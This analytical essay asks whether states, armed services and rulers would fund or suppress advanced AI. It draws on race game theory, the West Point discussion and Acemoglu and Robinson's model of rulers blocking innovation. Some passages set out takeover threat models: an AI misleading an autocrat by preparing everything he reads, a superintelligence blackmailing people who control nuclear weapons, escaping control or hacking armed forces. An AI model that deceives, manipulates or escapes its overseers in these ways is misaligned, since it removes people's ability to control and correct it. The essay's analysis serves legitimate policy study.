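# Would military powers fund or suppress advanced AI?

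## The question and the distinctions it needs

The question is whether military powers would fund or suppress advanced artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems able to do most of the mental work that people do, and perhaps much more. Some writers expect states and armed forces to build such systems because power will depend on them. Others argue that people who hold power, especially dictators, have reason to block systems that could cause them to lose it. Both groups are predicting what a few people in high office would do, and they often disagree because they have different people and different systems in mind.

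In a footnote to *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a discussion about very capable AI with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They considered whether the US military, or some other part of the government, would try to prevent AI of human level or above because of the risks. Chalmers reports a consensus that it would not, because prevention at home would only raise the odds that a foreign power built such AI first. On this reasoning, greater-than-human AI would carry risks for the US government, but Chinese AI of that kind, for example, would carry far greater ones. He adds that one might even expect an arms race once the possible consequences were understood.

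This is weak evidence. Chalmers gives no head count, cadets do not set policy, and the people in the room were guessing about their own side. The reasoning deserves more attention than the show of hands, because it is a short version of the race argument and because of where it appears in his paper.

### Chalmers's defeaters

The paper examines the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, that machine could do the same, and so on. Chalmers turns this into three premises. The first is that there will be AI, an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, "before long", which he takes to mean within centuries. The second is that if there is AI, then within decades there will be AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The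 third is that if there is AI+, then within decades there will be AI++, a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow, because if it covered anything that stops an intelligence explosion, the argument would show only that an explosion will happen unless something stops it.

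He then sorts defeaters into two kinds, on the grounds that someone who can do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war that wrecks technology or a shortage of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where people may not want to create such systems as the moment approaches, and active prevention, where somebody may step in to stop those who do, perhaps "by legal, financial, and military means". The West Point footnote is attached to the sentence about active prevention, in which Chalmers also doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

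Chalmers also considers other obstacles. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, or each gain might lead to a smaller one at the next step. Machines might also get better at tasks such as programming without getting better at the things people care about, and he lists waging war among these. He takes these possibilities seriously but thinks failures to use the capacity are a more serious obstacle, and that motivational failures are the most likely of those. He adds that it is far from obvious there will be any defeaters at all. His ranking makes the footnote more important than its position suggests. If a decision by somebody with power is the most likely thing to stop the process, an army is an obvious candidate to make that decision, and the cadets and staff had just concluded that one army would not.

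The computer scientist Marcus Hutter broadly agreed. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he called disinclination the most "(but not very)" likely defeater. The cadets and staff at West Point had doubted prevention because they thought a government would not want to prevent advanced AI, whereas Hutter argued that a government that did want to would struggle. He cited the long wrangling over climate change as a sign of how hard it is politically to resist technology or market forces, and he thought halting the development of faster computers would be even harder than halting AI research. Unlike the West Point argument, which depends on rivals abroad, his would hold, if correct, even in a world with a single state.

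*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) calls Chalmers's larger argument influential and lists later sceptics, including Thorstad (2024), who find its premises about accelerating growth poorly supported. Their objections don't settle whether military powers would fund or suppress advanced AI. A general can consider paying for a machine as able as a good staff officer without believing that it will go on to design its own successors. If the sceptics are right, he has less to fear from the machine and also less to lose if a rival gets it first.

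### Who acts, and what they do

The West Point discussion treated "the US military or other branches of the government" as one actor. That may do no harm for an American audience worried about China, but the general question requires distinguishing at least three actors. The state is the whole government in its dealings with other states. An armed service is an army, navy or air force as an organisation, with its own budgets, careers and habits. The ruler is the person or small group that holds state power. The ruler's interests can differ from the state's, because he may prefer staying in charge of a weaker country to losing office in a stronger one.

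Armed services have their own stake in AI because it changes their members' role. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, a 2023 article in a Marine Corps University journal, describes human operators first moving from controlling weapons directly to supervising them "on the loop", then leaving the loop altogether because they can't keep up physically or mentally. The article treats this as both an organisational and a strategic problem. A finance ministry might see the lost posts as savings, but the people who trained for twenty years to fill them would disagree.

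These actors also do different things. Sponsorship means that a state pays for a technology, either by funding research or by promising to buy the result. Funding research can produce something that no company would have made, whereas a promise to buy rewards companies for making the technology. Regulating means setting conditions on developers while letting them continue. Blocking means using power to prevent or delay a technology at home. Stopping a rival means doing the same to someone else's programme, where one's own laws do not apply.

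American politics in 2026 provided examples of several of these. In June President Donald Trump signed an order that regulates AI lightly. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order, which covers AI and cybersecurity, asks for a month's access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that would block rather than regulate. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that the bills would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal safety review was running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Both bills were still in committee when Landes wrote, after the November elections, so they are evidence of what some legislators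 wanted rather than of what the state had done.

The same officials can also adopt and regulate AI at the same time. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI more advanced than any now in existence. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and the department's comptroller. The committee must write a policy for adopting such systems and limiting their risks, and assess how people could override them and what adversaries are building. In a legal commentary on the act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed its adoption and others to impose standards on it. A military that means to rely on AI has good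 reason to insist on rules for it, so the Pentagon can't be classed from this law as simply for or against AI.

The difference between blocking AI at home and stopping a rival is sharper. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a greater-than-human system that would watch for further attempts to build such systems and prevent them until people understood the risks. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of equal ability. He argued that by the time its makers finished one at a given level, somebody else would have an ordinary system a level higher, and that a single breakaway project could do more harm than if nobody had tried. He thought an enormous feat of coordination might avoid the problem but was far from sure it was feasible. Closing its own laboratories is a simpler task for a government, but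 it does not stop a breakaway project elsewhere.

### Tool, agent, superintelligence

AI covers machines that have little in common from a ruler's point of view. A narrow tool does one kind of job, such as picking out vehicles in satellite photographs. A human-level agent matches people across most mental work and can pursue goals over long periods without step-by-step direction. A superintelligence is far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work.

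The definition of a human-level agent has two parts, ability and independence, and Chalmers's scale from AI to AI++ measures only ability. He thinks a system that answers questions or carries out set tasks, but has no goals of its own, would seem to pose fewer risks than an autonomous one, "at least if it is in the hands of a responsible controller". He doubts that AI would stay restricted in this way, because the best route to high ability may run through general intelligence, and somebody is likely to build systems with mental capacities like ours sooner or later. The restriction matters to a government while it lasts, because an agent that runs a campaign by itself requires much more trust than a very able adviser that waits for questions.

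Official terms do not reliably show what kind of AI is meant. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The new name covers the same systems that US law already called AI, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that forecasts demand for spare tyres would count, so an American budget line for Super Intelligence does not show how capable the purchased system is. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), points out that the order changes no statute, though it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. Agencies also need not revise old contracts and regulations, according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times'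 *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, so both names will appear in official records for years. The Sanders bill, however, concerns superintelligence in the ordinary sense. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes it as a ban on developing AI that could escape human control.

Congress has been no more exact about the human level. In section 1535, it told the Pentagon to prepare for "artificial general intelligence" without defining the term, which usually means AI with roughly human ability across the board.

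### Replaced by whom

People who expect rulers to suppress advanced AI usually say that it could replace rulers, which can mean three things. A foreign rival who has AI may defeat the ruler or force him to submit. A subordinate who controls it, such as a general or the head of a security service, may use it to remove him. Or the AI itself may take over, in which case the subordinate loses as well. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use the term "replacement effect" for a ruler's loss when an innovation makes his removal more likely.

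These dangers require different kinds of AI. A foreign rival or an ambitious general could benefit from narrow tools if they were good enough, and certainly from an obedient human-level system. A machine with no goals of its own will not plot against the ruler, but it may serve whoever gains control of it, which is why Chalmers's proviso about a responsible controller matters. For the AI itself to take power, it must pursue goals nobody gave it, or pursue its given goals in ways nobody wanted, and it must be capable enough to win.

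Scholars dispute how closely that last danger resembles ordinary politics. The economist Robin Hanson compared conflict between people and machines to conflict between generations, in which the old want to keep power and the young want to take it. He thought familiar tools such as contracts could manage it, with the old paying the young to preserve certain loyalties. Chalmers objected that the gap in power would be much wider than between parents and children. People might have too little to offer, and the machines might see little reason to respect human law. He thought the outcome would depend heavily on what the machines valued. If Hanson is right, a ruler could treat a powerful AI much as he treats a powerful heir, but he could not rely on that precedent if Chalmers's objection holds.

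The West Point consensus covers a specific case, in which a state is deciding whether to block AI of human level or above at home and a foreign rival is the greater danger. The same state might still decline to pay for the research. The footnote also doesn't cover a president who fears his own officers.

Whether a military wants AI can depend on which system is offered and who is deciding, as an invented case shows. An air force's generals lobby for money to buy software that predicts engine failures. A company then offers them a human-level agent that could plan and run an air campaign with a tenth of the staff. They resist, because it would eliminate their own jobs and those of the officers they trained. "The military wants AI" is therefore true of the air force for the first system but not the second. The defence minister still wants to buy the agent, because a neighbouring country has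 its own programme. The president wants to forbid it, because whichever general held the passwords could use it in a coup.

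## The case that rivalry drives states to build advanced AI

The defence minister who wants the agent because a neighbouring country has its own programme is making the same argument as the cadets and staff at West Point. They reason that no authority protects states from one another, so each must see to its own safety. AI adds to military and economic power, and a rival that gets far enough ahead may be impossible to catch. Holding back is therefore dangerous, even for a government that dislikes the technology and would prefer that nobody had it.

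The argument starts from realism, a school of thought in international relations. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a version called defensive realism, which holds that states act mainly to survive and ward off threats rather than to conquer. On this view, even a peaceful government can want powerful AI, because it can't be sure that its neighbour is peaceful too, or will still be peaceful in ten years.

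In the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, one state's effort to make itself safer makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. If a government can't tell whether a rival's new weapon is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms itself, and the rival then interprets that arming the same way.

AI makes the dilemma worse because rivals' progress is hard to judge. The political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that outsiders can count missiles, whereas progress in AI is harder to see because it is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert papers published by RAND and Perry World House. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum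 and Dung (2026) add that tests of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments may well disagree about how it has changed the balance of power.

Most people accept that AI adds to a state's power, but they disagree about how much it adds and how long one state could keep the gain to itself.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his model for a decisive military lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but by his estimate the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

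Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a gap of that size, because a huge workforce of automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in a few years. If the systems improved quickly enough, a lead of months might be enough. He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to protect the country that falls behind, because better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage warheads, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

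He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks an agreement on superintelligence would resemble a world with no nuclear warheads, where the first country to build some would dominate the rest. The arms treaties of the 1980s were far more stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. He proposes a wide American lead instead. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make its systems safer, he argues, but a country two months ahead could not. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting controls.

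This is advice to one government, and it predicts what that government will do only if officials believe it. Some have come close to believing it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman, writing that December, judged that the idea had not yet had much influence on American policy, which aimed at a general technological lead. By September 2026, as Rendall and colleagues record, Donald Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" That shows strong rivalry, but he could have meant chip exports and chatbots rather than superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

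### A game between two states

Aschenbrenner worries about losing control of a superintelligence as well as about losing the race. What a state should do depends heavily on how these two risks compare. A small game illustrates this, using invented numbers.

Two states each choose whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If one state builds it first and keeps control of it, that state scores 10 and its rival scores −10. If both hold back, both score 0. If the first system built escapes its builder's control, both score −40. When both states build, each has an even chance of finishing first. Let c be the chance that the first system stays under its builder's control.

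A state that builds alone can then expect 10c − 40(1 − c). A state that holds back while its rival builds can expect −10c − 40(1 − c). If both build, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, which leaves −40(1 − c).

| Chance of obedience | Build alone | Both build | Hold back while the rival builds | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.9 | 5 | −4 | −13 | 0 |
| c = 0.6 | −10 | −16 | −22 | 0 |
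| c = 0.6 with one project, 0.4 with two | −10 | −24 | −22 | 0 |

At c = 0.9 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, whether its rival holds back (5 against 0) or builds (−4 against −13). Both therefore build and get −4, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

At c = 0.6 a state no longer wants to build alone, because −10 is worse than 0. It still wants to build if its rival does, because −16 is better than −22. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because restraint lasts only as long as each side trusts the other. With these numbers, a state needs to see only a greater than 37.5 per cent chance that its rival will hold back for it to do better by holding back too. The game changes from one kind to the other at c = 0.8.

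In the bottom row of the table, a second project makes both sides hurry, and the chance of obedience, c, falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Joining the race then gives −24 and staying out gives −22, so a state should hold back even if it knows its rival is building. This result requires a large effect, however, because staying out is the better choice only if a second project pushes c below 0.45.

It also requires that defeat be much less bad than loss of control. If a government sees no difference between the two and scores a rival's controlled lead at −40, then in the bottom row joining gives −30 and staying out gives −40, so it joins. Katzke and Futerman describe a government with this outlook. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It counts Chinese dominance and an uncontrolled Chinese system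 as equally disastrous, so it builds because that is the smaller risk.

Researchers who model the race disagree about which game describes it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn on AI before the race ends. The game above leaves out these returns, which give a state a reason to continue even if it doubts it will ever reach superintelligence. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, disagrees with Aschenbrenner and provides sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of disaster, which seems fair because nobody knows the true figures. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, extends a series of games to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and concludes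 that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

### What racing does to caution

The bottom row of the table is based on the assumption that competition makes builders careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains how that could happen.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. The team with the highest value of x − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers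 a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability matters more when μ is large. When μ is small, a team wins mainly by taking fewer precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has raised the risk of disaster by ε without gaining anything. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions.

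With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, so disaster is as likely as success. The risk rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero if there are two teams with half the enmity.

Knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Take two teams with maximum enmity, in a race where skill counts for more (μ = 2). If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the formula gives full safety. If each knows only its own, the risk of disaster is one in three, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up. If both capabilities are known to both teams, the risk is about 42 per cent. In that case the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a bitter enemy close behind takes hardly any precautions. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's claim that a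 wide lead leaves room for safety, but it also gives a reason to reduce enmity.

There are exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill strongly affects who wins and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and they seldom win against many rivals.

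The model assumes that every team builds, which seriously limits its use for predicting what states will do. It can be used to predict how careful the competitors would be, but not whether a government would compete at all. In the model, a disaster is also never worse than losing to a bitter enemy, which makes racing look better than it should if the disaster is human extinction.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, removed both limits. Their two states can race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be many times the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, a race is the only stable outcome when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9,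 a race and a joint pause are both stable, as in a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning by racing. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard sees its chance and races.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, making a pause more plausible. This is the weakest part of their preprint. Their evidence is a series of open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024, but a government can fund a safety institute and a race at the same time. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

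### Whether speed helps

Kreps thinks developing advanced AI faster could make war less likely. In her view, the danger comes before it arrives, when governments know it is coming but can't judge how far their rivals have got. She compares this period with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Quick progress that rivals could observe would shorten the period. The finished systems might also help leaders avoid misunderstandings, for example by simulating how another government would react to a blockade.

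Her argument depends on openness as much as on speed. She assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through published tests and the scale of computing, and she admits that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose by it. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals can make teams cut precautions, which complicates her argument. Both can be right, since she is concerned with wars that start from miscalculation and they are concerned with accidents, but a government that followed her advice might lower the risk of war while raising the risk of accidents.

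The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks the pace itself is the problem, and cites AI companies as evidence. In 2025 they reported outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Brundage grants that experience explains part of the change. He also notes that the written policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind let each of them relax its safeguards if competitors do. Firms competing for customers are different from states competing for survival, but he expects the same firms to supply governments.

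The two also disagree about dates. In 2025 Kreps expected full human-level AI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is closer to right, little of Kreps's uncertain period is left to shorten.

In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", Brundage warns against an AI race but still seems to expect armed forces to join one. He writes that slow purchasing and a preference for human control may delay them, but that the disadvantage of being more cautious than other states "will grow intolerable".

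### Does the argument defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue against the race from its supporters' own premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If these premises hold, a rival that sees an American project nearing success has a strong reason to steal from it or attack it. Successful spying would let the rival keep up and erase the American lead, and a rival whose spying fails may resort to force.

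They see only a few ways around this. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The project might stay secret, which is hard when it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but then the contest is close and the winner has no time to spare for safety.

The same premises imply that loss of control is more likely. A gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave its makers the least time to learn how to control it. Finally, the few people in charge of a system that can defeat foreign armies could also use it to carry out a coup, which might end the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

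Katzke and Futerman conclude from this that the race is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. With those payoffs, a state does better by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. But the threshold is low mostly because of the gap between 10 and 2, and a government that valued victory at more than 2 would need to be more confident that its rival would hold back.

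Aschenbrenner had already accepted much of this. He expected "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and thought a tight race would be extremely dangerous. He disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about trust, because two governments that understand the stakes also understand what they could gain by cheating. Much then depends on whether each could detect the other's cheating in time.

Their argument also applies less well to governments that don't share its premises. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which a government can want without expecting a decisive advantage. A government may also be badly informed about the risk. If the true value of c is 0.6 but ministers believe it is 0.9, they will act as if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence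 as science fiction, which makes them less inclined to start a war over it but also less careful about losing control of it.

### Can a lead become permanent?

In the Perry World House and RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues against the claim that a rival's lead could be irreversible. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its warheads make it very dangerous to invade. AI would remove that protection only if it made possible a first strike that left no warheads for retaliation, or a nearly perfect defence.

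Fearon doubts that AI would let a state disarm a nuclear rival with a first strike. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed, and nobody can rehearse such an attack. The rival can also add decoys, move its launchers at random, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities beforehand. Fearon also doubts that an AI-driven economic boom, however large, would make it safe to conquer a nuclear power.

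He means this to cover superintelligence as well, although he concedes that he has no answer to a machine that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the warheads. Rendall and colleagues press this point, suggesting that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The objection is fair, but it gives little support to the case for racing because, as Fearon observes, if we may imagine the machine having any power we like, we have no grounds for trusting even our own government with it.

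A better reply is that leaders act on what they think a technology can do, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection. A president who wrongly believes that China is about to gain a permanent lead will still ask for money to prevent it. Fearon expects states to build new forces if AI makes their deterrents look weaker, so even his account allows for an arms race.

It also leaves more modest reasons to buy AI, which could help against opponents without nuclear weapons, or in fights over territory that nobody would risk a nuclear war for. Fearon compares this to Azerbaijan's early use of drones, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. An army would pay for advantages of that size, but they wouldn't justify a crash programme that set safety aside.

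Another political scientist, Jeffrey Ding, argues that racers put too much weight on arriving first. In his view, national power comes far more from spreading a general technology through the economy than from inventing it. He and Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about electricity and AI in a 2023 article. Katzke and Futerman draw on that article to argue that if AI improves gradually, the gains will cross borders and a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier. On this view, a country that invents a human-level agent but doesn't use it in its factories and supply depots could fall behind one that gets the agent two years later and uses it everywhere.

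Fearon argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to go through factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. He suspects the most important military gains from AI will go to the country that uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient, and he thinks doing so depends more on politics and organisation than on AI.

Aschenbrenner's account offers a reply to Ding, because he expects AI to do much of the spreading itself. Automated workers would build robot factories, which would build more robots. The first superintelligences might even be decisive before they were widely used, for instance by hacking into armed forces that lack superintelligence and shutting them down. So the disagreement is largely about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. A sudden leap would favour the inventor, while slow progress would favour whoever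 adopts AI best. Sceptics who doubt that AI would design ever better AI at an accelerating rate in effect side with Ding.

Ding's argument affects what a worried state should fund more than whether it should spend the money. The state would train soldiers to use AI and buy it for ordinary offices before funding a national laboratory for superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States make AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter enemies' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If that could work, a state that declined to race would not be helpless, but it would still need to spend heavily on military research, presumably including some on AI.

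These arguments assume that a state is a single actor with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, since a ruling party is also competing to stay in power. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps China's leaders will "decide AI threatens the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] and impose stifling regulation", but he added that he wouldn't count on it.

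## The case that rulers block technology that could replace them

Aschenbrenner mentions in passing that China's leaders might come to see AI as a threat to their party. Others expect rulers in general to react that way, and they argue from the ruler's interests instead of the state's. The simplest version of their argument assumes that people at the top of governments and large companies allow others only as much freedom as they need to be useful, and want nobody stronger than themselves nearby. If so, a ruler won't help to create a machine that could overpower him, however much it might benefit the country.

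The word "stronger" covers both power that others could use against a ruler and ability that works for him. Rulers fear the first, but they value the second and go to some lengths to find capable subordinates. Someone could therefore accept both assumptions and still expect rulers to pay for a very capable AI if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could control it. The argument applies only to rulers who doubt that they could.

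Subordinates have historically been the greatest danger to autocrats, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that autocrats in particular have reason to be wary of AI. He argues that an AI could take control of an autocracy more easily than a democracy because power is concentrated. If one man makes the decisions and an AI prepares everything he reads, the AI needs to mislead only him. In a democracy, it would also have to overcome a legislature, courts, rival parties and the press.

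The historical evidence for this case is sound. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But coups are easy to count because they remove the old ruler. An AI that controlled a ruler might leave him in office to sign what it drafted, which would make the takeover harder to count.

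A ruler can also face a danger without acting on it. Whether he blocks a technology depends on what he would gain from it and what he would lose by refusing it.

### Acemoglu and Robinson's model

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) argues that rulers block technology that would make their countries richer when it threatens their hold on power. Otherwise, a ruler who taxes a country has an interest in its growth. Acemoglu and Robinson think the common explanation, that people who would lose money stand in the way, is incomplete. A group strong enough to stop an innovation could instead allow it and take a share of the proceeds, but only if it stayed strong, because a ruler who has lost office cannot make anyone keep a promise to compensate him.

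Their model has a ruler, a population of citizens and an endless supply of would-be rulers. The citizens' output is A, which depends on the technology they use. An innovation costs nothing and raises output to αA, where α is greater than 1. The ruler lives on taxes, and he gets nothing once he has lost office. Each period runs as follows:

1. The citizens start with the technology they had before.
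2. The ruler adopts the innovation or blocks it.
3. Chance settles how much it would cost to replace him.
4. The citizens keep him or replace him.
5. If they replace him, the new ruler adopts the innovation or blocks it.
6. Whoever is now in power sets the tax.

Replacing a ruler costs an average share μ of output if he has adopted the technology, and γμ if he has blocked it. The actual cost can be higher or lower than the average by up to half of output. It can even be negative, for instance when the ruler is so incompetent that the country would save by getting rid of him. A high μ means that he is well entrenched, and a low μ means that he faces strong competition. The number γ is at least 1 and measures how much of his advantage he destroys by adopting.

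The model is easiest to solve from the end. A new ruler always adopts, because that increases his revenue. Citizens whose ruler has already adopted therefore gain nothing from a newcomer, and they replace the ruler only if the cost is below zero. He survives with probability ½ + μ. If he has blocked, removing him also brings the innovation, so the citizens will pay up to α − 1 to be rid of him. He then survives with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Since adoption multiplies his revenue by α, he adopts when

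α × (½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1),

where any survival probability that comes out above 1 counts as 1, and any below 0 counts as 0. When both lie between those limits, he blocks if γ is greater than α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ).

In an invented example, an innovation raises output by 10 per cent (α = 1.1) and adopting it cuts the ruler's advantage to a third (γ = 3). A ruler with no advantage (μ = 0) adopts, because he survives with probability 0.5 if he adopts and 0.4 if he blocks. At μ = 0.2 he blocks, because he is then certain to survive, while adopting would leave him only a 0.7 chance and the extra revenue doesn't make up for that. At μ = 0.45 he adopts again, because his chance of surviving is 0.95 and the extra revenue is worth the small risk. He blocks when μ is between about 0.08 and 0.41.

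Blocking is therefore most likely when competition is limited but the ruler is still insecure. A ruler who faces strong competition can't protect himself by refusing an innovation, because the citizens will replace him with somebody who accepts it. A thoroughly entrenched ruler can accept it without fear. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) concluded that a country can develop under either kind of government, citing the United States for strong competition and Germany for secure elites.

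The result depends on γ being greater than 1, and Acemoglu and Robinson suggest three reasons why adopting an innovation might weaken a ruler. First, it may enrich his competitors, as industry enriched manufacturers who then wanted a say in government. Second, he may no longer know where to expect trouble. A ruler with 100 battalions and ten provinces, two of them restless, can put 50 battalions in each of those two. If new industries could make any province restless, he has to put ten in each province. Third, he may hold office because he suits present conditions, so a change in conditions puts his position in doubt. All three could apply to AI. For example, the company that builds a human-level agent may become a political force, or the ruler may not know which of his officers has learned to use it best.

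Acemoglu and Robinson then add income that a ruler gets from holding office and that the innovation does not increase, such as rents from land. The more of this income he has to lose, the more likely he is to block. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely, because it gets more out of new technology. Blocking can end in this version, because each time a ruler falls, his successor adopts some new technology, and taxes on the modern economy may eventually matter more than the old rents. They warn that this could take a very long time.

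Rulers are also less likely to block an innovation when it would bring a larger gain. In the basic model, a ruler who adopts an innovation always has at least an even chance of staying in power, so he will never block one that doubles output. If advanced AI would raise output as much as its promoters expect, it is among the innovations rulers are least likely to block, unless most of their income comes from something like oil or land.

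### What a foreign threat does in the model

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the ruler may also learn that another country could invade. An invasion is more likely to succeed if the invader's technology is advanced and the defender's output is low, and a conquered ruler loses everything. Adopting the innovation raises output, which makes conquest less likely. A severe threat therefore makes blocking the innovation less attractive, especially when the enemy is more developed.

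This is the race argument from the ruler's side, but the effect is limited in the model. An innovation that raises output by a tenth can improve the chance of avoiding conquest by at most a tenth. The ruler with μ = 0.2 was comparing 0.77 for adopting with 1 for blocking. The threat of conquest can raise the 0.77 to at most about 0.85 relative to blocking, so he still blocks. A dangerous neighbour would change his mind only if the innovation helped a great deal against that neighbour.

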